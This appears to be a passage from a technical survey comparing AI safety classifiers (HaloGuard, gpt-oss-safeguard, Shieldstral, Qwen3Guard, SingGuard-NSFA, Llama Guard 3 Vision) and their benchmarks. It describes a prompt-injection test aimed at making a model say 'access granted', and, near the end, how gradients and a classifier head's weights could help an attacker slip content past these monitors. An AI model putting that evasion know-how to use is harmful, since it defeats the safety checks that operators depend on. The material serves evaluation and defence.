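| Nemotron Safety Guard | All listed categories | A safety label, with "Needs Caution" for unclear cases | The label is "unsafe" or, if the operator is strict, "Needs Caution" |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | The prompt, under the rules learned in training | A label that combines verdict and category | The label belongs to an unsafe category |

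### HaloGuard 1.0 and its written constitution

Astroware AI released HaloGuard 1.0 in July 2026. Its developers began with a constitution, a written set of rules for what to block and which similar uses to allow. They adapted the idea from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public. The constitution covers 29 harmful areas and 17 harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in all. The developers used it to generate training data, but the finished classifier doesn't read it, so operators can't change the rules just by editing the text, as they can with Llama Guard's list.

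For each harmful subcategory, the developers had a language model write harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same topic. A request for help with arson and a question about how fire investigators detect arson might both contain the word "accelerant". If such words appear equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier can't rely on them and has to learn the difference in purpose. The developers trained it on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages.

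*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 over seven prompt benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. These are the developers' own figures, and the model screens only prompts. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, these rates would mean 905 correct flags and about 43,000 false alarms. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a false positive rate of 3.5% in some places and 4.7% in another.

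The developers also used the published training portions of four of the seven benchmarks as style references and as difficult examples. They excluded the test questions, but the classifier learned from similar ones, which may give it an advantage on those benchmarks that would not carry over to an operator's own traffic.

Results in other languages were much worse. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the model learned to associate other scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They then translated harmless prompts too, but the released 0.8B model still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to scarce training data in those languages, since the larger model has the same weakness.

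### Comparing scores when taxonomies disagree

On the guns and illegal weapons prompts in Meta's test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.798, while OpenAI's moderation service had 0.035. Random guessing would score about 0.02. The OpenAI service had categories for violence, hate and self-harm, among others, but none for weapons, so its low score reflects a difference in policy more than poor detection.

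Developers of these classifiers recognise the problem, which Inan and colleagues attribute to the lack of a standard taxonomy. *ShieldGemma* adds that two datasets can define the same kind of harm differently. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers built on another taxonomy may score lower on the WildGuard test for that reason alone.

One response is to map one taxonomy's categories onto another's, but some categories have no counterpart. For example, Google's Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, has no category for self-harm. Even where categories match, the taxonomies may draw the line between safe and unsafe differently, as the two Llama Guard guidelines on self-harm do.

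A classifier that reads its categories as text offers another option, which is to put the benchmark's own categories in the prompt. Inan and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's moderation dataset:

- With its original list, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837.
- With OpenAI's categories, it had 0.847.
- With descriptions and two to four examples for each category, it had 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service.

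Most of the improvement came with the examples. Llama Guard also did worse when it had to name the category of unsafe text as well as recognise it, partly because it had not been trained to distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. Rewriting the list helps, but it doesn't make Llama Guard a classifier for every policy.

People also disagree when they apply the same policy. Three annotators labelled each item in the WildGuard test, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. The final labels follow the majority, so a classifier can be marked wrong on an item even though one of the three annotators chose the same label.

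HaloGuard's developers tried to measure how much such disagreements affect scores. They reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent errors and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Among the harmful prompts that HaloGuard had supposedly missed, the figure was 77%. One benchmark, for instance, labelled a request for a joke about men as harmful. After they corrected the labels, the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

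That 4.4-point gain is larger than HaloGuard's 3.9-point lead over the next best classifier in the same report. However, the developers judged the labels by their own constitution and corrected only their own model's scores. A fair comparison would require someone else to review the labels and rescore every classifier. The correction barely changed the false-alarm results, because the developers judged 97% of the false alarms they reviewed to be real errors.

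A shared taxonomy would not settle every case either. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that general classifiers miss harm in technical language. For example, a "haircut" in finance is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to account for risk, and a classifier that doesn't know this meaning may let through a request to conceal one. The paper introduces a test for finance, medicine and law, with 13 categories partly inspired by the MLCommons list. Its own classifier outperformed WildGuard on this test by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

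Some of Choi and colleagues' labels are debatable. They label a question about betting with several bookmakers for a guaranteed profit as harmful, even though they note that this isn't always illegal. They also label many ordinary questions about medicine, finance and law as safe, but an AI that answered one with specialised advice would break the rules in Llama Guard 3's default list.

Operators with their own labelled examples can avoid much of this problem by training the classifier on them. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, whose definition of harm differs from Meta's. With 20% of the training examples, it did about as well as plain Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of them, so training on Meta's taxonomy had reduced the number of examples the model needed to learn a different one.

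## gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which read the policy at run time

Some operators want to find content that the hazard lists of Llama Guard and its successors don't cover. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. The lists may also omit new kinds of harm, and at first there are few examples of these for training a classifier. The right verdict can also depend on the product. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of text that can be fine for a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of image classifiers, which developers usually train and test under one policy, as if safety depended only on the image.

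gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral deal with these problems by reading the operator's policy at run time.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both are retrained versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight general language models, and both read only text. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to judge. The model writes its reasoning and then states whether the content breaks the policy. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

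The method comes from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI gave the model policies to apply and rewarded it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it after seeing how people use the product. Changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

An operator can read the written reasoning to look for the cause of a wrong verdict, but it isn't always reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company did not directly train the reasoning, which can therefore contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. An operator checking which rule a post broke may find one that isn't in the policy.

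OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and asking for a verdict under each. An item counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, 43.2% for the much larger general model gpt-5-thinking, and about 32% for each of the two original gpt-oss models.

These percentages look low because one wrong verdict fails the whole item. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that about 86% of single verdicts were correct, or about 93% with ten policies. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. The gpt-oss-safeguard models score clearly higher than the original gpt-oss models, but the 120-billion-parameter version has only a small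 advantage over the one a sixth of its size. On ToxicChat, where each item needs only one judgement, the two sizes had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9.

OpenAI suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks, because it can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. gpt-oss-safeguard also takes too much time and computation to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI screens content with smaller classifiers first, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait for the response. If the background check finds a problem, the system intervenes later, so a harmful response may be visible for a while.

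Prompt injection is a risk here, as it is for Llama Guard. OpenAI ran similar tests in a chat setting. A system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message was meant to make it say so anyway. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard passed 51.2% of these tests, compared with 63.9% for the original gpt-oss model of the same size. The larger one passed 72.8%, compared with 78.0%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the models for chat, and the tests did not involve classification. Still, operators should not assume that the classifier will ignore commands in the user text they give it.

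### Shieldstral

The French company Mistral AI released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, reads text and images, and runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its input has three parts: an instruction that describes the setting and how strict to be, a query with one yes/no question, and a document with the content to judge. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the logits for "yes" and "no".

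Mistral AI's model documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, advises operators to ask about one policy per query, so checking content against ten policies takes ten queries. Operators can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe. This takes only one query, but the score doesn't show which policy the content breaks.

*Shieldstral* describes a training set of about 54.1 million examples. About 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.5 million included images, and a language model generated the other 4.4 million. The public datasets had incompatible categories, so Mistral's researchers converted every label into the answer to a yes/no question. They also paired examples from jailbreak datasets with a strict instruction and examples about response quality with a lenient one. If two datasets treated borderline content differently, the model could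 learn to connect the difference to the instruction.

The researchers then checked the public labels with another language model and discarded examples where its output didn't match the label. This removes many mistakes, but it may also remove difficult examples that the checking model misclassified.

Each harmful text appeared with several questions. For a violent post, the correct answer was "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to a question about a category that did not apply. A model that had learned only to recognise harmful text would answer "yes" to both.

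Public datasets seldom distinguish between closely related categories, so the researchers generated examples that do. They gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a similar category to avoid. The language model rewrote the text to violate only the target category, then wrote one question about each category. If the target is theft and the similar category is fraud, the rewritten text describes a theft, so the answer is "yes" to the question about theft and "no" to the one about fraud. Because the text is identical in both examples, Shieldstral can answer both correctly only by using the question. HaloGuard's developers varied the text instead, pairing harmful and harmless prompts on one topic, so their classifier had to learn from differences in the text.

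A language model can't rewrite an image in this way, so for images the researchers varied only the questions. They used about 2,000 phrasings and reversed the meaning of roughly 30% of them, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"

To measure what each step contributed, they tested several versions on a validation set with fine-grained categories:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
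| Base model, with no safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Final model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The base model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers were "yes". A classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77, higher than that of the version trained only on public data. That version's precision was far above the 62% that guessing would give, but it missed more than half of the violations. Training with the generated data more than doubled recall but lowered precision. To recover the precision, the researchers blended the resulting model's weights with those of the public-data version and, in a small proportion, a general instruction-following model.

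### One question under two policies

Suppose a user writes "Which red wine goes with roast lamb?" The question is harmless. A recipe site for adults has a policy that allows questions about food and drink but forbids encouraging dangerous drinking. A chat app for teenagers has a policy that forbids asking for or recommending age-restricted goods. OpenAI's ready-made policies for teenage users also cover such goods.

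Under the recipe site's policy, gpt-oss-safeguard might reason that the user wants to match a wine to a meal, that the policy allows such questions and that nothing in the text encourages dangerous drinking, and conclude that the question complies. Under the teen app's policy, it might reason that wine is an age-restricted product and that the user is asking for a recommendation, and conclude that the same question is a violation.

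For Shieldstral, each operator turns the policy into a query. The logits below are invented for illustration:

| Operator | Query | Logit for "yes" | Logit for "no" | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Does this text encourage dangerous drinking? | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.03 | Pass |
| Teen app | Does this text ask for or recommend an age-restricted product? | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.90 | Flag |

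The weights and the user's words are the same in both rows, and only the query differs. The gradient with respect to the user's words also differs between the two policies.

If the teen app's query were only "Is this text unsafe?", Shieldstral would probably give the wine question a low score, since few people would call it unsafe. The app would then miss a violation of its policy because the query did not express that policy. Any test of a run-time classifier therefore partly tests the wording the testers chose.

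### Why the accuracy figures disagree

Mistral's researchers compared Shieldstral with other open classifiers on public text benchmarks. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both had an average F1 of 84.9. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists averages of 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69.1 for Llama Guard 4.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, got very different results in a study for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They ran 14 classifiers, not including Shieldstral, on 79,331 items. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 75.1% of the unsafe items and had an F1 of 38.0. Llama Guard 4 missed 66.7%, and Qwen3Guard-4B missed only 16.0%. The miss rates depended heavily on where the items came from:

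| Source | Unsafe items | Missed by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Missed by Llama Guard 4 | Missed by Qwen3Guard-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 80% | 78% | 20% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 64% | 37% | 5% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 17% | 7% | 45% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 19% | 8% | 0% |

The first two classifiers missed fewer than one in five items from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, which contain openly harmful requests. But these sets make up less than 1% of the unsafe items. About 73% of the unsafe items, and all of the safe ones, are from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of ordinary text that is often rude or offensive. Harsh and colleagues labelled these items automatically using scores from Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, and counted an item as unsafe if its highest score on seven kinds of toxicity was above 0.5.

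Such a label marks offensive language, which a safety policy may permit. Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of the items in the study's profanity category, but Meta's default category list for Llama Guard 3 doesn't include profanity, and Llama Guard 4 uses a similar list. Much of Llama Guard 4's miss rate therefore seems to reflect a difference in policy.

Some labels may also depend on text that the classifiers never read. Harsh and colleagues describe their test as covering only prompts, but for each item in RealToxicityPrompts they averaged the scores of the prompt and its continuation. If a prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation scores 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the label is "unsafe". A classifier that passed this mild prompt would be right about the text it read, but the test would count a miss. BeaverTails raises a similar doubt because Mistral AI uses it to test the classification of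 responses, and a classifier that reads only the prompt can't find harm that is in the response. In Mistral AI's test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 83.8.

Borderline labels explain less of the gap. When Harsh and colleagues raised the threshold for an "unsafe" label from 0.5 to 0.7, the recall of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b rose from 24.9% to 33.4%. Most of that increase came from a change in the mix of items, because the higher threshold left far fewer unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. Their figures imply that recall on that source alone rose only from 20% to about 27%.

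The wording of the policy probably matters more for gpt-oss-safeguard. In Mistral's test on the prompts of RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, it had an F1 of 83.9, while Llama Guard 4 had 43.9. Llama Guard 4 did badly on toxic language in both comparisons, as its fixed list would suggest, but gpt-oss-safeguard did badly in only one, so it can evidently recognise toxic language under a suitable policy. Harsh and colleagues gave it a separate policy for each harm category but did not publish the wording. They also kept the models' default settings, whereas Mistral's researchers set the reasoning effort to high. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI advises operators to write clear, structured policies. Running the same items under both teams' policies would show how much the wording contributed.

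Qwen3Guard's recall depends heavily on whether its "controversial" label counts as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which gave Qwen3Guard a recall of 84.0% and first place. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall to 46.8% and put Qwen3Guard tenth. Mistral's researchers averaged the results of both rules. Qwen3Guard's high recall also came with many false positives. The precision that Harsh and colleagues report implies that it flagged about 46% of the safe items, compared with about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. They ranked the classifiers by recall alone, so a classifier that flagged everything would have come first.

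The 75% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often gpt-oss-safeguard would miss a harmful request to a chatbot. Mistral's averages are probably closer to ordinary use, but Mistral developed one of the models it compared, and the averages don't show the large differences between languages. On Indonesian prompts, Shieldstral had an F1 of 55.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 78.5.

### How closely classifiers follow a new policy

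A classifier can do well on these benchmarks without using the policy much, because most policies forbid roughly the same things. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested its own classifier, BabelGuard-7B, with and without the policy text. On one set of prompts, F1 was 0.97 with the policy and 0.95 without it, so almost all of the classifier's accuracy came from its training. The policy helped more on responses, where it raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.66.

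*LPG* (2026) ran a more demanding experiment. It took items that violated a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier designed for custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. In the rest, it apparently enforced the deleted rules. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, changed its verdict in 82% of cases when it reasoned first and 64% when it did not. With the full policy, DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had nearly equal F1 scores, so a general tendency to answer "safe" is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral.

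Mistral's researchers built a test with 52 narrow categories. Each question came with one text that violated the category and another that violated only a similar one. A classifier that only detected harm in general would flag both. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 94.1. The test used different categories and language models from Shieldstral's training data, but the researchers made both by rewriting safe texts in the same way. This should have favoured Shieldstral, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard's higher score more convincing. The averages are a weak guide to performance on any one policy. On defamation, Shieldstral scored 91.9 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 67.6, but on threats to state security, Shieldstral scored 74.4 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 91.1.

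Each question in Mistral's test concerns one category, while a real policy may have dozens of rules that modify one another. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested such policies on 1,000 long conversations between users and chatbots. A model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The test has three levels:

- At the first level, the rules are independent. A policy has 16 of them on average.
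- The second level adds exceptions and conditions. A rule against advice on drug doses might not apply to verified doctors, for example. The average policy has 29 rules.
- At the third level, the policy uses invented concepts that it defines itself, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The average policy has 33 rules.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In one, the model read the whole policy and listed the violations. In the other, it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it. These are the shares of conversations for which the list was exactly right:

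| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
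| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

The scoring is as strict as in OpenAI's own test. A score of 38.6% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each of the 16 rules if the errors were independent. An operator who only needs to know whether to block a conversation could therefore get much more accurate results than the table suggests.

The drop at the second level is too large for scoring alone to explain. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had to find the relevant exceptions itself, its score fell to 2.0%, but it reached 42.3% when the policy was organised in advance. It could apply most of the rules but could not work out how they related to each other. Judging each rule separately recovers much of the accuracy, but takes about 29 queries per conversation instead of one.

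Many of the errors came from matching words without checking what they meant in context. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else. Models also applied exceptions when one phrase seemed to fit but the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out.

Zhang and colleagues did not test Shieldstral. It answers one question at a time, so an operator with a policy of this kind would have to work out which exceptions apply to each question and write them into the instruction or the query.

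## Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingGuard-NSFA, which classify from internal vectors

Shieldstral takes its score from the logits for "yes" and "no", so it relies on the part of a language model that predicts words. Other classifiers replace that part with a classification head, a small layer that turns the model's internal vector into scores without generating text. The model computes this vector, a list of numbers, at each token from the text up to that point.

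### The linear head and its cost

The vector in *HaloGuard 2.0* has 1,024 numbers. With *h* for the vector, the head computes:

(P(safe), P(unsafe)) = softmax(W*h* + b)

W is a table with one row of weights for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and b adds a constant to each result. The head computes the same kind of weighted sum as the earlier classifier with three inputs, but its inputs come from inside a language model. The head has 2 × 1,024 + 2 = 2,050 parameters, while the model beneath it has about 0.8 billion.

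A model that writes its verdict produces the first token of the label in the same pass that reads the text, but each further token takes another pass. These extra passes add up when a classifier judges a response at every token. With a five-token label and a 300-token response, it would have to generate 1,500 label tokens, whereas a head would compute 300 small sums. For a single verdict, a head saves much less computation, and hardly any compared with a classifier that writes only one token.

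### Qwen3Guard's two variants

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The generative variant, Qwen3Guard-Gen, writes a severity level, a harm category and, for responses, whether the main model refused. The streaming variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has separate heads for prompts and responses. The prompt head classifies the user's message once, at its end, while the response head classifies the response at every token.

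Both variants classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Unsafe" means harmful in most settings, and "controversial" means that whether the text is harmful depends on the context or the application. Few training examples were clearly controversial. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team therefore trained some models on a larger share of safe examples and others on a larger share of unsafe ones, which made some stricter than others. If these models disagreed about a text, the team labelled it "controversial".

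The response head also needed a label for every token, but the training data had only one label per response. To find where an unsafe response turned harmful, the team cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate if Qwen3Guard-Gen judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial. This test alone could flag a harmless opening, because some models continue almost anything in a harmful way, so a large language model also judged the text up to that token without predicting what came next. The team gave the whole response's label to the first token that met both conditions and to every token after it.

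Qwen3Guard-Gen can check unfinished responses too, but it has to reread the text each time. If it checked a 320-token response every 32 tokens, it would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens in total. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each of the 320 tokens once.

### Stopping early and stopping wrongly

Suppose a user asks how to photograph a wedding outdoors and the reply begins "Shoot the bride from the left". A streaming classifier might produce these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

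| Token | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Safe |
| the | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | Safe |
| bride | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.21 | Controversial |
| from | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 | Safe |
| the | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | Safe |
| left | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Safe |

If the operator treats "controversial" as unsafe and stops at the first flagged token, the user sees only "Shoot the bride", which looks much worse than the full sentence. To avoid this, the Qwen Team flags a response only when two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial. The next token, "from", is rated safe, so the reply continues. In a harmful response, this rule lets at least one more token through.

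The rule matters because a long response gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Evaluations of streaming classifiers count a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point (*NExT-Guard*, 2026). If a head wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless tokens and the errors were independent, it would stop 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of harmless 500-token responses. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce this to about 0.05%. The real benefit is smaller because consecutive tokens have almost the same preceding text, so errors tend to cluster.

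To measure how quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts, the Qwen Team asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token fell within that sentence, so the user might still have seen part of it. Detection was harder when the text included the main model's reasoning, which is long and informal, and the classifier caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

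An operator can also hold back the newest part of a response and rewrite it if the classifier flags it. The Qwen Team tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with a 40-token buffer and up to five new attempts. A larger Qwen model judged 85.7% of the responses safe, up from 47.5%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

Judging unfinished text lowers accuracy somewhat. For the largest models, the streaming variant's average F1 is 88.3 on English prompts and 81.1 on English responses, compared with 90.0 and 83.9 for the generative variant. The smallest model's F1 drops much more on RTP-LX, the multilingual toxicity benchmark, from 74.8 to 64.4. All of these averages use whichever treatment of the "controversial" label scores better on each benchmark, a choice that an operator can't make in advance for unlabelled traffic.

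### SingGuard-NSFA's slow and fast modes

SingGuard-NSFA is meant for agents that use tools. It looks for threats such as stolen passwords and destructive commands, and leaves violence and sexual content to other classifiers. Its categories fall into seven domains:

- For queries, the domains are prompt injection and jailbreaks, malicious code and cyberattacks, theft of sensitive information, dangerous operations and tool abuse, and resource abuse, which means making an agent waste computation.
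- For responses, they are hazardous actions and leaks of sensitive information.

In the slow mode, the model writes an analysis and then lists the domains that apply. In the fast mode, it reads the text once and passes the last token's vector to a separate head for each domain. Each head has a hidden layer of 64 units before its two logits, so it is not purely linear. The system flags the text if any head's score exceeds 0.5. For a query that told an agent to read stored passwords and send them to an outside address, three of the five heads scored above 97% and the other two scored below 0.1%.

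Ant Group's team first trained the model to write analyses, then froze its weights and trained the heads on its vectors. On one A100 graphics card, the slow mode takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per item and the fast mode takes 45 to 57 milliseconds. The fast mode detects threats almost as well. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that the largest model's F1 on queries is 96.95 in the slow mode and 96.36 in the fast mode. The written analysis helps more with naming the threat than with detecting it. The smallest model's average F1 across the five query domains is 88.1 with the analysis and 80.2 without it.

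Operators can add a head for a new risk without retraining the model or changing the other heads. Extra heads add little time because the model computes the vector only once. Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 raised the time per query from 45 to 54 milliseconds.

The heads that the team added to a frozen Llama Guard 3 helped most on the team's own benchmark of 63,431 queries, about half of them harmful, in 133 languages. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 67.7 to 85.2, and its recall rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. Meta had not trained it to detect threats such as prompt injection, so much of the gain comes from a change in policy. Still, the vectors inside Llama Guard 3 evidently contained information about these threats that its written labels did not express.

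The gain came with many more false alarms. The reported F1 and recall imply that precision fell from 95% to about 78%, and that the share of harmless queries flagged rose from about 2% to about 23%. On 3,435 queries adapted from five public benchmarks, F1 rose by only 3.0 points. The team acknowledges that its results on its own benchmarks may be inflated, because it also wrote the taxonomy and generated the training data.

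### Smaller classifiers

Opir, Stepanov and Smechov's family of encoders, computes one vector for the text and one for each candidate label, then scores how well each label fits the text. The operator can change the labels at run time, as with Llama Guard's category list.

Stepanov and Smechov compared Opir with other classifiers on 12 tests using macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe". The most accurate Opir model averaged 0.805, almost matching the 0.806 of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Safety Guard. However, Opir's three highest scores were on tests from WildGuard and Aegis, and its training data included parts of both projects' training sets. The smallest Opir model, built on an encoder with 32 million parameters, averaged 0.624.

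For a text of 1,024 tokens, Nemotron Safety Guard took a median of 98 milliseconds, compared with 26 for the most accurate Opir model. But in the same tests, Nemotron Safety Guard processed 62 texts per second and the Opir model processed 51, so which one is faster depends on how the operator runs them.

Many operators have no graphics card to spare for a classifier. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small classifiers for ordinary processors. They used distillation, in which a large model labels examples and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled about 97,000 prompts in seven harm categories. The researchers then tested the students on prompts with independent labels and timed them on a six-core desktop processor. Macro F1 in this table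 is the average over the seven categories, so a classifier loses points if it detects harm but names the wrong category:

| Classifier | Parameters | Macro F1, standard prompts | Macro F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
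| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word and letter frequencies | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

The students scored about five points lower than the teacher on standard prompts, but the differences on adversarial prompts were within the margin of error. The main drawback of the small encoders was false alarms. DistilBERT flagged about twice as many harmless prompts as the teacher, and MiniLM-L6 about four times as many. The generative student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, avoided this problem but was five times slower than DistilBERT.

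The last row shows a simple statistical model that counts words and short strings of letters. It named the categories of standard prompts better than any neural student, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which Cruz Filho and colleagues had chosen because they resembled harmful ones. None of the classifiers caught every harmful prompt. The teacher flagged 73.6% of them, DistilBERT 77.1% and Qwen2.5-0.5B 70.8%, whether or not they named the right category.

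### What a head means for white-box access

With a linear head, the log-odds of "unsafe" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and the weights are the difference between the two rows of W. The direction that lowers the log-odds fastest is therefore the same for every vector, and anyone who has the head can compute it from W. But an attacker can't set the vector directly, so they still need a backward pass through the whole model to find how each change to the input would change the vector.

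That pass takes about as much compute as it does for Llama Guard. Classifiers that reason before giving a verdict differ more, because the words they choose interrupt the gradient. SingGuard-NSFA can give a verdict from its heads or through a written analysis, but its developers intend the heads to screen all traffic and the analysis to examine what the heads flag. An input that passes the heads would never reach the analysis, so an attacker could target the heads alone. The attacker would still have to lower all five query scores, as with ShieldGemma's six.

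The response heads are harder for a user to attack, because the main model's word choices interrupt the gradient there too. The user also has to keep the verdict "safe" throughout the response, not just at the end.

An operator can train private heads on a public model. Attackers could then compute how the vector changes with the input, but they wouldn't know exactly how the heads turn it into a score. They could train substitute heads on similar data and hope that their perturbations also work against the private ones.

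Whether a head makes a classifier easier to fool is a separate question from how much computation an attacker needs to get the gradient. The published evaluations of Qwen3Guard, SingGuard-NSFA and Opir include no gradient-based attack. The Qwen Team does warn that its classifier, like most others, may miss paraphrased or disguised prompts. Llama Guard 3 with SingGuard's heads would suit a direct test because the model beneath the heads is unchanged. If researchers trained heads for Llama Guard 3's own categories and attacked the model with and without them under the same limits, any difference in robustness would come from the way the classifier gives its verdict.

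## Meta's white-box test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

In November 2024, Meta published a gradient-based test of its own classifier, something missing from the evaluations of Qwen3Guard, SingGuard-NSFA and Opir. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn et al., 2024) introduced a version of Llama Guard for conversations about images and measured how often gradient-based attacks got harmful conversations past it.

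### The model and its ordinary accuracy

Llama Guard 3 Vision is an 11-billion-parameter classifier that Meta built by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model that reads text and images. It judges either a prompt with one image or both the prompt and the main model's written response. Its instructions have the same four parts as the original Llama Guard's, and it uses the 13 default categories of Llama Guard 3. The privacy category has an extra rule for images. If a user uploads a photo of a real person and asks who it is, the classifier should flag any response that tries to identify the person, even if the name is wrong.

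For the training data, people wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's Llama models wrote harmless and harmful responses. The team used jailbreaks to get the harmful ones. It also added text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training data, each paired with a dummy image. The final sets had 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification.

On Meta's internal test, the model was much better at judging responses than prompts:

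| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classification | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3 | 5.2% |
| Response classification | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8 | 1.6% |

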